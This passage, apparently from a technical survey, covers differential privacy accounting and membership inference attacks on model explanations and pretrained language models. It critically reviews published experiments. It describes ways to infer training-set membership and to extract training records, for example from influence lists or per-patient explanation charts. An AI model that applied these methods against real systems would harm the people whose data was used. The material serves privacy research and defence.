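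When a data holder uses the same data again, the epsilons of the successive releases add up, and so do the deltas. This is called composition. If the clinic publishes a count with fresh noise every week while its patients stay the same, an attacker can average the counts to cancel much of the noise. Four releases with an epsilon of 1 each have a total epsilon of 4, which raises the highest possible TPR at 1% FPR from 2.7% to 55%. Data holders therefore divide a total epsilon, called the privacy budget, among their releases.

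Adding up the epsilons of separate releases often overstates the total privacy loss. Kazan and colleagues consider releases with an epsilon of 0.05 each and an attacker who starts out 50% sure. With simple addition, the limit on the attacker's confidence passes 80% after 28 releases. With the tightest calculation, which allows a small delta, it passes 80% after 96.

Group privacy applies to people who contributed several records. A guarantee that protects one record with an epsilon of 1 protects a group of four with an epsilon of 4. If each hospital visit is a separate record, a patient with four visits therefore has much weaker protection than a patient with one.

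The unit of privacy is whatever the guarantee counts as one record. For a language model, it may be one sequence of text, one document or everything from one person. If the unit is a sequence and a novel fills 200 sequences, an epsilon of 1 per sequence becomes 200 for the whole novel, which gives no meaningful protection. Using the document as the unit would solve that problem, but it would not protect an article that appears on 50 websites, because removing one copy leaves 49 in the data.

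The unit of protection can also include a period of time. Kazan and colleagues imagine a subscription service that publishes statistics daily and protects each day of a user's data with a small privacy budget. Subscribers stay for a year, so their exposure accumulates. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that someone subscribes, the limit on the attacker's certainty rises to 83% after a week and 96% after a month, where each limit holds with 99% probability.

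### When an explanation needs its own budget

Post-processing and composition determine whether a developer can explain a privately trained model without weakening its guarantee. A gradient uses only the model and the user's query, and so does a counterfactual found by changing the query until the model's answer changes. Such explanations are post-processing, so the developer can provide any number of them without further privacy loss, provided the model itself has a guarantee. Adding noise to an ordinary model's explanations does not protect the predictions returned with them.

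Other explanations are computed from the training data again, such as a list of the records that most influenced a prediction. The model's guarantee does not cover them, so each one needs its own noise and share of the privacy budget. Suppose a model has an epsilon of 2 and the developer answers 60 such requests, each with an epsilon of 0.1. By simple addition, the total epsilon is 8, and the highest possible TPR at 1% FPR rises from 7.4% to nearly 100%.

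No reasonable privacy budget is enough for a list that shows actual training records. A record outside the training data has zero probability of appearing on the list, so differential privacy limits a member's probability of appearing to e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. A useful list would show some members far more often than that. To keep the guarantee, a developer would have to publish something less specific, such as noisy totals of influence over large groups of records.

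### Stating the guarantee as attack success

Epsilon and delta are an indirect way to describe the risk of an attack. Dong and colleagues proposed a more direct one, called f-differential privacy (f-DP). It uses a curve, f, that gives the smallest share of members that any attack must miss at each FPR:

1 − TPR ≥ f(FPR)

An epsilon and a delta together define one such curve, made of straight line segments. A curve that fits a particular procedure more closely can rule out many more attacks.

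Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) is a version of f-DP with a single parameter, mu (μ). It guarantees that telling whether the target is a member is at least as hard as telling which of two normal distributions a single number came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages are μ apart. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, the limit is:

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

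Mu affects the TPR in the same way as the gap between members and non-members in the inner-product test, but mu limits all attacks, whereas the gap described one attack on exact averages.

A data holder can achieve a given mu by adding Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the largest change that one record can cause, divided by mu. One patient changes the clinic's count by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives a mu of 0.5. The total mu for successive releases is the square root of the sum of their squared mus, so four releases with a mu of 0.5 each have a total of 1 rather than 2.

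The next table uses conversions from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026). Each row describes one guarantee in two ways and gives the highest TPR each description allows at 1% FPR.

| Mu | Epsilon when delta is 0.00001 | Highest TPR, from epsilon and delta | Highest TPR, from mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 81% | 9.2% |
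| 1.5 | 7.1 | 99.9% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | nearly 100% | 37% |

Dong and colleagues consider a mu of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically not private. Kulynych and Honkela suggest converting guidelines for epsilon with delta at zero into cautious values of mu by dividing epsilon by five.

Gomez and colleagues argue that developers should report mu because epsilons are comparable only when their deltas are equal. For example, Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of one in a billion is more private than with an epsilon of 6 and a delta of one in 100,000. They found that mu described the privacy of DP-SGD almost perfectly at typical settings. But mu does not suit every procedure, and if a developer knows only one epsilon and one delta above zero, with no details of the procedure, no finite mu is certain to hold.

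Developers can also use attack success to decide how much noise to add. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) includes this approach in a "flurry of recent works" on making guarantees easier to understand. Kulynych and colleagues choose the highest TPR they will accept at a given FPR, then search for the least noise that guarantees attacks stay within that limit. Developers usually choose an epsilon first and calculate the attack risk from it, which overstates the risk and leads to unnecessary noise. When Kulynych and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify sentence sentiment, their method improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points over the usual one for the same guaranteed limit on attacks. The model with less noise has a larger epsilon, so it would look less private in a report that gave only epsilon.

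Kulynych and colleagues warn against limiting only an attack's average accuracy. If accuracy is limited to 75%, the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 10% false-positive rate (FPR) could in the worst case be about 30 percentage points higher than under the usual method. They recommend limiting the TPR at a low FPR instead, but leave open which rates would be acceptable under data protection law. A 5% FPR, a common standard in science, would produce mostly false alarms when few of the candidates are members.

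## Experiments on model explanations

An explanation reveals more about a model than the prediction alone, and it may reveal something about the training data. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, the model's guarantee also covers many explanations, because they are post-processing. Most models have no such guarantee, so researchers have to attack the explanations to measure how much they reveal about the training data.

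### The same attacker with and without the explanation

Oksuz and colleagues define the leakage caused by an explanation as a difference between two runs of one attack:

leakage from the explanation = attack score with it − attack score without it

The score can be any measure of success, such as the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Both runs must use the same predictions, the same background knowledge and the same number of queries. Suppose an old attack queries the model once per record and finds 1% of members, while a new attack asks for an explanation, makes 100 further queries and finds 4%. The extra three percentage points may come from the explanation or the queries, and only a run with the same queries but no explanation can distinguish their effects.

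Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation. Each calls for a different response from the developer.

| Path | How the attacker obtains the explanation | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service returns it along with the prediction | Limit or blur what the service returns |
| Attacker-derived | The attacker works it out from ordinary predictions | Protect the predictions too |
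| Secondary disclosure | Another person's explanation leaks, or that person shares it | Restrict access to stored explanations and delete old ones |
| Privileged access | The attacker can see the model or its training process from the inside | Restrict access to the model and training records |
| Released global artifact | The developer publishes a simpler model that imitates the original | Test the simpler model before publishing it |

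A developer who switches off explanations stops only the attacks that need the service to supply them. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues on an image model that returned only labels. The attacker used at most 500 queries and estimated independently which features mattered. The attack was precise at a low FPR, but only because it concentrated on records that looked especially vulnerable, so it missed many other members.

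Secondary disclosure can harm people who were never in the training data. Luo and colleagues attacked explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using the explanations customers received to recover features those customers had submitted. Private training does not protect these customers because it covers only the training records.

### Feature scores

The simplest feature score is the gradient, the prediction's sensitivity to each feature. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that gradients tend to be smaller for members. They attribute this to training, which pushes the decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the model switches from one class to another) away from the training records. Members therefore usually lie where the model is confident and small changes to the input barely affect the prediction, while non-members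 more often lie near the boundary, where the prediction changes steeply.

A very simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a model with two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p for the correct class. Its gradient for feature i is:

gradientᵢ = p(1 − p) × weightᵢ

For a member with p = 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01. For a non-member with p = 0.6, it is 0.24, so every entry in the gradient is about 24 times as large. The attacker computes the variance of the entries, which is almost 600 times as large for the non-member, and classifies a record as a member if its variance is below a threshold. The attacker can choose the threshold by training a shadow model on similar data.

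Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on six datasets, always with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack beat guessing on shopping records and on hospital stays in Texas. Both models were overfitted. The Texas model classified 98% of its training records correctly, but only 52% of new ones. On census records and on records of diabetic patients, the models did not overfit and no attack worked, including one that used the loss.

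The gradient attack also failed on two sets of photographs, even though the models trained on them overfitted badly. Gradient variance differs so much between images that a single threshold cannot separate members from non-members.

The relation between gradient size and membership also depended on the number of features. In experiments with artificial data, there was almost no relation when records had up to about 100 features. One appeared between about 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the models began to fail on their own training data.

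Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that the gradient helped an attacker who already had the loss, so this attack does not show that gradients add to what a prediction reveals. A possible reason is that the gradient, as in the simple model, depends on the record only through p, which also determines the loss. Gradients of this kind are therefore most useful to an attacker when the service returns a label and an explanation but withholds its probabilities.

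Shokri and colleagues could not infer membership from LIME or SmoothGrad explanations. Both methods run the model on many slightly altered copies of the input. LIME then fits a simple model to the outputs, while SmoothGrad averages the gradients. They conjectured that such explanations resist membership inference because the altered copies are unlike the model's training data. But they tested LIME only on models with 1,000 training records, and at that size even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data. Later attacks on image models succeeded with both methods.

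### Stronger attacks on image models

Some images have large gradients whether or not the model trained on them, and LiRA offers a way around this problem. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, applied LiRA to vision transformers, a type of image model. They took models that others had trained on a large image collection and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a smaller dataset. The attacker tries to tell which images were in the smaller dataset.

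The attacker runs LiRA with fine-tuned shadow models, but replaces the loss with one number computed from each explanation, such as the variance of the feature scores or the sum of their absolute values. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using explanations that multiply each gradient entry by the value of the corresponding pixel.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC | Precision at 10% prevalence |
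|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the variance | 0.12% | 0.56 | 12% |
| LiRA on the variance | 2.5% | 0.61 | 74% |
| LiRA on the loss | 5.4% | 0.57 | 86% |
| LiRA on the sum of absolute scores | 9.3% | 0.64 | 91% |

The first two attacks use the same number from the same explanation, but one finds about 20 times as many members as the other. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is safe.

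The last attack also beat the loss-based attack, although it does not require the image's correct class. This seems to conflict with what Shokri and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the gradient in a deep network, unlike in the simple model above, is not a fixed function of the model's confidence, so it may carry extra information that an image-by-image comparison can detect. However, Huang and colleagues compared the attacks on only one dataset, one model and one kind of explanation. They also did not combine explanations with the loss, so they did not measure what an explanation adds for an attacker who has both.

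Their results also varied widely. On photographs of food, the strongest attack identified about 20% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. On traffic signs, it identified about 1%. SHAP scores a feature by averaging its effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other features. An approximation to SHAP gave much weaker results than plain gradients on every dataset, with TPRs between 0.2% and 0.6%.

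Liu and colleagues (2024) used explanations to decide which parts of an image to alter. As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, the attacker ranks the pixels by importance, alters the most or least important regions, and records how the model's confidence falls as the changes accumulate. A classifier uses this sequence to predict whether the image is a member. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the attack had an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 across seven kinds of explanation. Its TPR was 2.2% to 3.7% at an FPR of 0.1%. If one in ten of the images tested were a member, 71% to 80% of the images flagged at that FPR would be members.

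Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that didn't use explanations. It split the image into segments and altered those instead, and it still did much better than older attacks. Much of the gain therefore came from repeatedly querying the model with altered images, which an attacker can also do against a service that provides no explanations.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) lists results that support the same conclusion, for a version of Liu's attack that also uses the loss trajectory, a record of how the loss on an image changes during training. On CIFAR-10, this version's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was between 3.8% and 4.1% for all seven kinds of explanation. These explanations work in very different ways, so if the attack's success came mostly from them, switching between them should have changed the TPR more.

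Ben Hmida and colleagues built their own attack, which uses only the explanation, without the label or the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% ranged from 1% to 10% across the same seven kinds of explanation. On traffic signs, the TPR reached 44% for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Several choices favoured this attacker. The researchers ran the attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best run. The attacker also already held 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, but removing this overlap lowered the TPR for SmoothGrad only moderately, from 10% to 6%, and barely changed the TPR for SHAP.

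The choice of non-members mattered more. Members and non-members usually come from the same source, and with that setup the TPR on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.5%. The much higher figures came from training the attack on non-members from a different source. An attack trained this way may learn to recognise where an image comes from instead of whether the model trained on it. If the non-members in the final test also differed from the members, some of the reported leakage would be unrelated to membership.

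### Counterfactuals

The distance from a record to its counterfactual roughly measures how far the record lies from the decision boundary. Members tend to lie further from the boundary than non-members. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023) used this tendency to build an attack that flags a record as a member if its counterfactual is far away. A second version of the attack applies a test like LiRA's to the distance.

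An attacker who receives only labels can estimate the same distance by altering a record until its label changes, but this may take many queries, whereas a counterfactual reveals the distance in one query.

The results depended heavily on the data and on the method of generating counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues report an AUC of 0.679 and a TPR of 5.13% at an FPR of 1% when CCHVAE generated the counterfactuals for HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications. If 10% of the applicants tested were members, only 36% of those flagged at that threshold would be members. In several settings with census and diabetes records, the attack did little better than guessing. So an attacker who relies on this distance cannot assume that a service leaks membership just because it offers counterfactuals.

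Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, come closer to comparing attacks with and without explanations. They trained a model to judge from 14 brainwave readings whether a person's eyes were open, then attacked it with shadow models. The attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker also received counterfactual explanations.

Precision, however, rose only from 70% to 71%, so the attack flagged more records but its flags were hardly more reliable. Flagging more records can raise accuracy if most of the tested records are members. The pool was probably uneven, since the attack's accuracy in one setting was 26%, far below the 50% that random guessing would achieve on an even pool. Ezzeddine and colleagues did not compare the two attackers at the same FPR, which would have shown whether counterfactuals helped the attacker tell members from non-members or only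 led it to flag more records.

### Explanations that show training records

To pick the training records that most influenced a prediction, an explanation can measure each record's influence, the change in the loss when the developer leaves that record out of training:

influence = loss without the record − loss with the record

An attacker who has a target's record can submit it to the model and check whether the explanation includes that same record. Shokri and colleagues found that it often does if the record was in the training data, because a training record tends to strongly influence the model's answer about itself. The test gives a false positive only when someone else's training record happens to be identical to the target's.

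An attacker who starts with no training records can collect them. Random queries work poorly because a few unusual records, especially mislabeled ones, influence predictions for most possible inputs, so the attacker keeps getting the same records. Shokri and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that looks for inputs on which the records already found have little influence. When the data had many features, the algorithm recovered almost the entire training set. When the data had fewer features, they used each recovered record as a new query and still recovered a significant part of the set. Minorities' data were at high risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

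These experiments mostly used logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, because calculating influence exactly requires retraining the model once for every record left out. For larger models, the amount of computation needed to calculate influence was itself an obstacle to offering such explanations.

A record's self-influence is its influence on the model's loss for that same record. Reference models help an attacker estimate this quantity. Cohen and colleagues used self-influence scores to identify members among images, but Oksuz and colleagues note that computing the scores requires access to the model and its training process. The attack is therefore better evidence of what an auditor or employee could learn than of the risk from a public service.

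Model explanations can also contain training data in less obvious forms, such as charts. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) studied seven explanation methods in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*. Some return training records, and others draw charts from them. One chart has a line for each patient in the training data, showing how the patient's predicted risk of heart disease would change if their age were different and everything else stayed the same. The developer draws a similar chart for every other feature.

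An attacker who can match one patient's lines across the charts can recover the patient's record. Each line shows the model's prediction for every possible value of one feature, while the patient's other features keep their real values. At the feature's real value, each line therefore gives the prediction for the patient's actual record. The attacker finds the prediction that all the lines share and reads off the feature value where it occurs on each line. This works if the lines share exactly one prediction and it occurs only once on each.

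Even a chart of averages can help an attacker if its points lie at the exact values in the training data. The attacker checks whether each of the target's values appears on the relevant chart and, if they all do, flags the target as a member of the training data. The attack can be wrong because the values may belong to different people. A developer could defeat this particular check by plotting the curve at evenly spaced values.

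Müssener and colleagues report that all seven explanation methods are vulnerable to membership inference and that four allow an attacker to extract training records. Their standard for successful membership inference is low, since an attack only has to beat 50% accuracy on a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members. The extraction results are more convincing, because some of the methods return training records by design. For example, one counterfactual generator has an option to choose its examples from the training set. Developers use this option to keep counterfactuals realistic.

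A developer may instead explain a complicated model by publishing a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. Oksuz and colleagues report that Naretto and colleagues found some surrogates more vulnerable to membership inference than the models they explained. The leakage depended on how closely the surrogate imitated the original and how much it overfitted. Query limits don't protect a published surrogate, since anyone with a copy can query it as often as they like.

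### Defences and attackers who adapt

A defence that protects a model's predictions may leave its explanations exposed. MemGuard, for example, adds noise to a model's probabilities to mislead membership attacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that in tests by Liu and colleagues, their attack still achieved an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard for four kinds of explanation.

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried to directly protect the explanations produced by 15 methods. If a method had adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less. Otherwise, they limited extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. They report that this cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The next table compares some of their CIFAR-100 results with those for a model they trained with DP-SGD, at an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.00001. Each figure is the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

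| Explanation | No defence | Altered explanations | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (absolute gradients) | 18.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| SHAP | 11.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.4% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| ProtoDash (representative examples) | 14.9% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Anchors (features that fix the prediction) | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

The 62.3% figure for Anchors is too high to be membership leakage from a correctly trained private model. The stated epsilon and delta correspond to a mu of about 2, which limits every attack to a TPR of about 14% at an FPR of 0.1%. Anchors finds its explanations by querying the model with altered inputs, so the explanations are post-processing and the limit should apply to them. Either the private training went wrong or the attack detected something other than membership, such as the source of the images.

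Another result raises doubts about what the attack detects. Ben Hmida and colleagues improved the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%, which should make members much harder to spot. Yet for six of the seven explanations they tested, the TPR changed by little more than one percentage point. They conclude that the leakage comes mainly from the explanation methods rather than overfitting. But an attack that recognised the source of an image would produce the same result, and the reported cuts in leakage would then partly reflect better concealment of the source.

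The experiments measured an explanation's usefulness by its stability, or how little it changes when the input changes slightly. This measure ignores whether the explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but explain nothing, so the reported average loss of at most 3.3% in usefulness is not very reassuring.

A more basic problem is that the researchers tuned their defence against their own attack and then evaluated it with the same attack. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a new attack on the altered explanations. If the service added fresh noise each time, the attacker could also request the same explanation repeatedly and average out the noise. Or the attacker could ignore the service's explanation and derive one from the model's predictions. *DeepLeak* reports no test against these adaptations.

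In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) added noise to SHAP scores from a fraud model that three simulated banks had trained together without pooling their records. Attack accuracy fell from 51.58% to 49.75%, and eight of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten. They state that their attacker did not adapt to the noise. They also tested the attack on only 1,200 explanations, for which random guessing has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The attack's accuracy was therefore consistent with guessing even before they added noise, so there was little leakage to remove.

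Private training does not depend on guessing what an attacker will do. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models with epsilons from 0.5 to 8, and their strongest attack on these models did little or no better than chance. They report that the models stayed accurate, perhaps because the models had already learned most of what they needed before the private fine-tuning. They did not check whether the explanations remained useful.

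Accuracy fell further in other experiments. Ezzeddine and colleagues trained their brainwave model from scratch, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 90% at an epsilon of 10 and to 82% at an epsilon of 1. For a model that located people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, accuracy fell from 100% to 86% and 40% at the same epsilons. Liu and colleagues found that DP-SGD weakened their attack but could substantially damage the model's accuracy and explanations, according to Oksuz and colleagues.

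Ezzeddine and colleagues also found that counterfactuals raised attack accuracy even after private training, from 26% to 43% at an epsilon of 1. They built their generator from the original training data, so the model's privacy guarantee would not cover the counterfactuals. The doubts about the uneven pool also apply to these figures.

Patel and colleagues designed explanations with their own differential privacy guarantee, which protects the records used to compute them. The noise added to provide this guarantee makes the explanations less faithful to the model. Unlike an untested filter, the guarantee holds against attackers who adapt to the defense.

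### Explanations of language models

These results do not transfer easily to large language models, because nearly all of them come from small models trained on images or tables, and many of those models had memorised much of their training data. Ben Hmida and colleagues' original CIFAR-100 model classified every training image correctly but only 45% of new ones. Gul and Homayounvala tuned one of their models to overfit so that there would be a membership signal to detect.

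Direct evidence on language models is limited. Oksuz and colleagues, who checked the literature up to 2 August 2026, describe explanations of text and language models as "sparsely covered" by mature privacy attacks. None of the nine membership inference studies in their survey used text.

A language-model service may offer several features that resemble the explanations in these experiments. Token attributions score how much each token in a prompt affected the answer, much as a gradient scores pixels. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, gives an attacker more output to examine and might repeat training text. An interpretability tool that a developer publishes for others to run is a global artifact, which the developer cannot easily withdraw. Tools that search the training corpus for passages matching an answer are closer to lists of influential records, because they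 show training data directly.

The comparison with and without the explanation would work for each of these. A fair test of a reasoning trace would give both attackers the same amount of generated text, so that any advantage did not come merely from having more of it. For token attributions, both attackers should have the same log-probabilities, since attributions might add nothing once the attacker knows the loss, as Shokri and colleagues found for gradients. How much an attacker can detect also depends on how differently a language model behaves on members and non-members.

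## Experiments on pretrained language models with known training data

Researchers can measure this difference when they know exactly what a language model trained on, either because they trained it themselves or because its data are public. Most of these experiments concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Early attacks on pretrained models mostly failed, which could mean the models leak little about individual records or only that the attacks were weak.

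### Attacks with and without reference models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, apply LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, to text. They train each reference model on a random half of a large text collection, so any given record is in the training data of about half the models. For each record, they fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of the models that did not. The score compares how likely the target's loss is under each distribution:

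score = likelihood under the "in" distribution / likelihood under the "out" distribution

Suppose the loss on a news article averages 2.9 for models that trained on it and 3.0 for models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.85, the score is about 2.7. An attacker who initially gave the article a 10% chance of being a member should raise that to about 23%. To choose a threshold, the attacker scores texts known to be non-members and picks the value that only, say, 1% of them exceed.

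Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so most attacks on language models do without them. The simplest is the loss attack, which wrongly flags clichés and other predictable text. A variant divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text compresses well. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%. Most words in a sentence about a committee meeting are easy to guess, but the chairman's surname is not, so a high probability for the surname suggests that the model was trained on the sentence.

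### Near-chance results on the Pile

Duan, Suri and colleagues (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) tested membership inference attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Members and non-members came from the same sources, and most attacks did little better than guessing.

Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, later ran newer attacks on the same benchmark. On six of the seven sources, including Wikipedia, medical papers and web pages, no attack against a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had an AUC above 0.54. At an FPR of 1%, the loss attack found between 0.4% and 1.1% of members from these six sources. The exception was code from GitHub, with an AUC of 0.68 and a TPR of 13%.

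One of the two explanations Duan and colleagues offer for the weak results is that the training set is huge and the model processes each record only about once, so no single record has much effect. Their measurements fit this. Attack success rose sharply early in training, then gradually declined as the model processed more data. Removing duplicates from the training data also lowered attack success slightly.

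The other explanation is that members and non-members overlap. Duan and colleagues measured how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) the test texts shared with the training data. If twenty newspapers print the same press release and nineteen of the copies are in the training data, the twentieth is formally a non-member, although the model has trained on nearly all of its words. A better attack could not solve this problem, because the member and non-member texts are nearly the same.

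Excluding such near-copies biases the comparison, because the benchmark removes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data but keeps members that are equally unoriginal. This may partly explain the GitHub result. Programmers copy a lot of code, so the filter would leave unusually original files among the non-members.

### Stronger attacks on 4,000 models

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the lack of reference models was the cause. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on samples from C4, a large collection of web pages. Their largest experiments used more than 50 million samples, about a thousand times as many as earlier studies.

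The first experiments followed a common recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter and one epoch (a single pass through the data). The attacker had 128 reference models.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1 billion | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing at every model size, so the earlier attacks had missed a real signal. But the signal is modest even for an attacker with far more resources than most, and adding more reference models would hardly help. Doubling the number of reference models from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2% for the 140-million-parameter model.

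The table shows no steady trend with model size, and training details may explain some of the variation. When Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model with a different learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, the AUC after one epoch was 0.573 instead of 0.678. Larger models can fit individual records more closely, but those in the table were also trained on more records. When every model was trained on the same 8.3 million samples, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

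Repetition had a much clearer effect. The attack's AUC against the 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one epoch. When the researchers halved the data and trained for two epochs, keeping total training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For the 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 500,000 samples, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. By the thirteenth epoch, the attack was almost perfect. These results support Duan and colleagues' first explanation.

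However, a higher AUC did not always mean more confident detections. In the experiment with halved data, the second pass did not improve the TPR at very low FPRs and sometimes reduced it.

### Decisions that change when the model is retrained

An attack's average success rate can stay steady across training runs while its predictions about individual records change. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same samples, changing only the random seed that determined their order. They attacked every copy using the same reference models. The AUC was 0.752 and varied by less than 0.01 between copies.

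For each record, they then calculated how often two of these copies would lead to different decisions. If the attack flags a record in a share s of the copies, this flip rate is:

flip rate = 2 × s × (1 − s)

The flip rate is zero if the decision never changes and 0.5 if the attack flags the record in half the copies. At an FPR of 2%, the decisions for 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. About 40% of members had a flip rate of at least 0.4, meaning the attack flagged each of them in between 28% and 72% of the copies. At an FPR of 1%, the researchers found no clear example of a member that the attack reliably flagged, even when they allowed a flip rate of 0.2.

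Training order may explain part of this. Records processed late in training tend to be easier to detect, while the effect of earlier ones fades. One copy of a web page can therefore be detectable when another copy of the same page is not.

Suppose an author uses a membership inference attack to check whether a model trained on a particular article. If the attack does not flag the article, this is very weak evidence that the article was absent from the training data, since the same attack might flag it after another training run on the same data. Hayes and colleagues argue that a flag is also unreliable when the attack's decision is effectively random, even if it happens to be correct.

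A flag still carries some information, because coin-flip decisions were common for members but affected only 0.03% of non-members at the same FPR. However, the FPR is an average over many non-members, and the author needs to know the chance that the attack would flag this article if the model had not trained on it. That chance may be higher than average for an article that resembles others in the data.

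These models were also easier to attack than usual because they trained on only about 3% of the recommended amount of data. For the 140-million-parameter model with ordinary training, 713 of the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores were members, in a pool where half the records were members. If one record in ten had been a member, only about 22% of the records above the same score threshold would have been members.

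A long work gives an attacker more evidence than a single passage. If an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on each passage, and a book has 100 passages whose scores vary independently, the average score over the book would have an AUC of about 0.9. In practice, passages from one book share a style and subject, so the errors in their scores do not fully cancel out.

### Detecting a text and extracting it

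Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how detectable a record was and how easily they could extract it, although people often take successful membership inference as a sign that a model has memorised a text and might reproduce it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the same 1,000 top-scoring records and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and for most records it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or less.

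This makes sense because detection needs only a small change in probability. If training on a passage raises its probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁵, an attacker with good reference models may notice, but the model still won't output the passage. A developer who tests only for extraction could therefore miss a membership risk, and a successful membership attack is not evidence that the model can reproduce the text.

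### How much output an attacker needs

LiRA, the loss attack and Min-K% need the log-probability of every token in the tested text, which many services withhold. Some services might show probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position, which would often leave out the tokens that certain attacks rely on. Min-K% depends on the least likely tokens in the text. An attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) concentrates on positions where the correct token was not the model's first choice, because fine-tuning on a text raises the correct token's probability there too.

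An attacker who receives only text can try to estimate the missing probabilities, as *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* does. A simple method is to count how often a word appears in repeated answers, but rare words require many samples, since a word with a probability of one in a thousand appears on average once in a thousand samples. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes PETAL, an attack that instead uses the similarity in meaning between the model's tokens and the real ones as a proxy for probability.

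*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests for membership using text the model generates, without its probabilities. The model is given the first half of a text and asked to generate 50 or 100 continuations. Each continuation is scored by how much of the real second half its matching n-grams cover, and the highest score is used as the membership score.

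Against OpenAI's GPT-4, the attack had an AUC of 0.84 on a test whose members were Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and whose non-members were written after March 2024. The difference in dates could have raised the score, because a model can continue an article about an old subject more accurately even if it never trained on that article. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.57.

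Pythia was also tested on the Pile, where members and non-members come from the same distribution. The table shows results for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss minus a smaller model's loss | Log-probabilities from both models | 0.62 |
| Loss | Log-probabilities | 0.56 |
| Min-K% | Log-probabilities | 0.56 |
| N-gram coverage | Text | 0.54 |
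| Picking the original from among paraphrases | Text | 0.50 |

With 1,800 test records, random guessing would have a standard error of about 0.014, so the gap between n-gram coverage and the loss attack is small. Withholding log-probabilities therefore offers little protection against these simple attacks, mainly because the attacks achieve little even with log-probabilities. Withholding them matters more against an attacker with good reference models, who needs a precise loss.

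Full access to a model's weights allows other attacks. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, change the model slightly to make it worse at a given text, then measure how its internal activations shift. They report large improvements over other attacks. But they had fine-tuned the models to memorise the members, and their non-members were facts from after pretraining or false answers. The attack may partly have learned to recognise unfamiliar or false statements. The result is also weak evidence that the attack would work on text that a model processed once in pretraining.

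### Scores for single tokens

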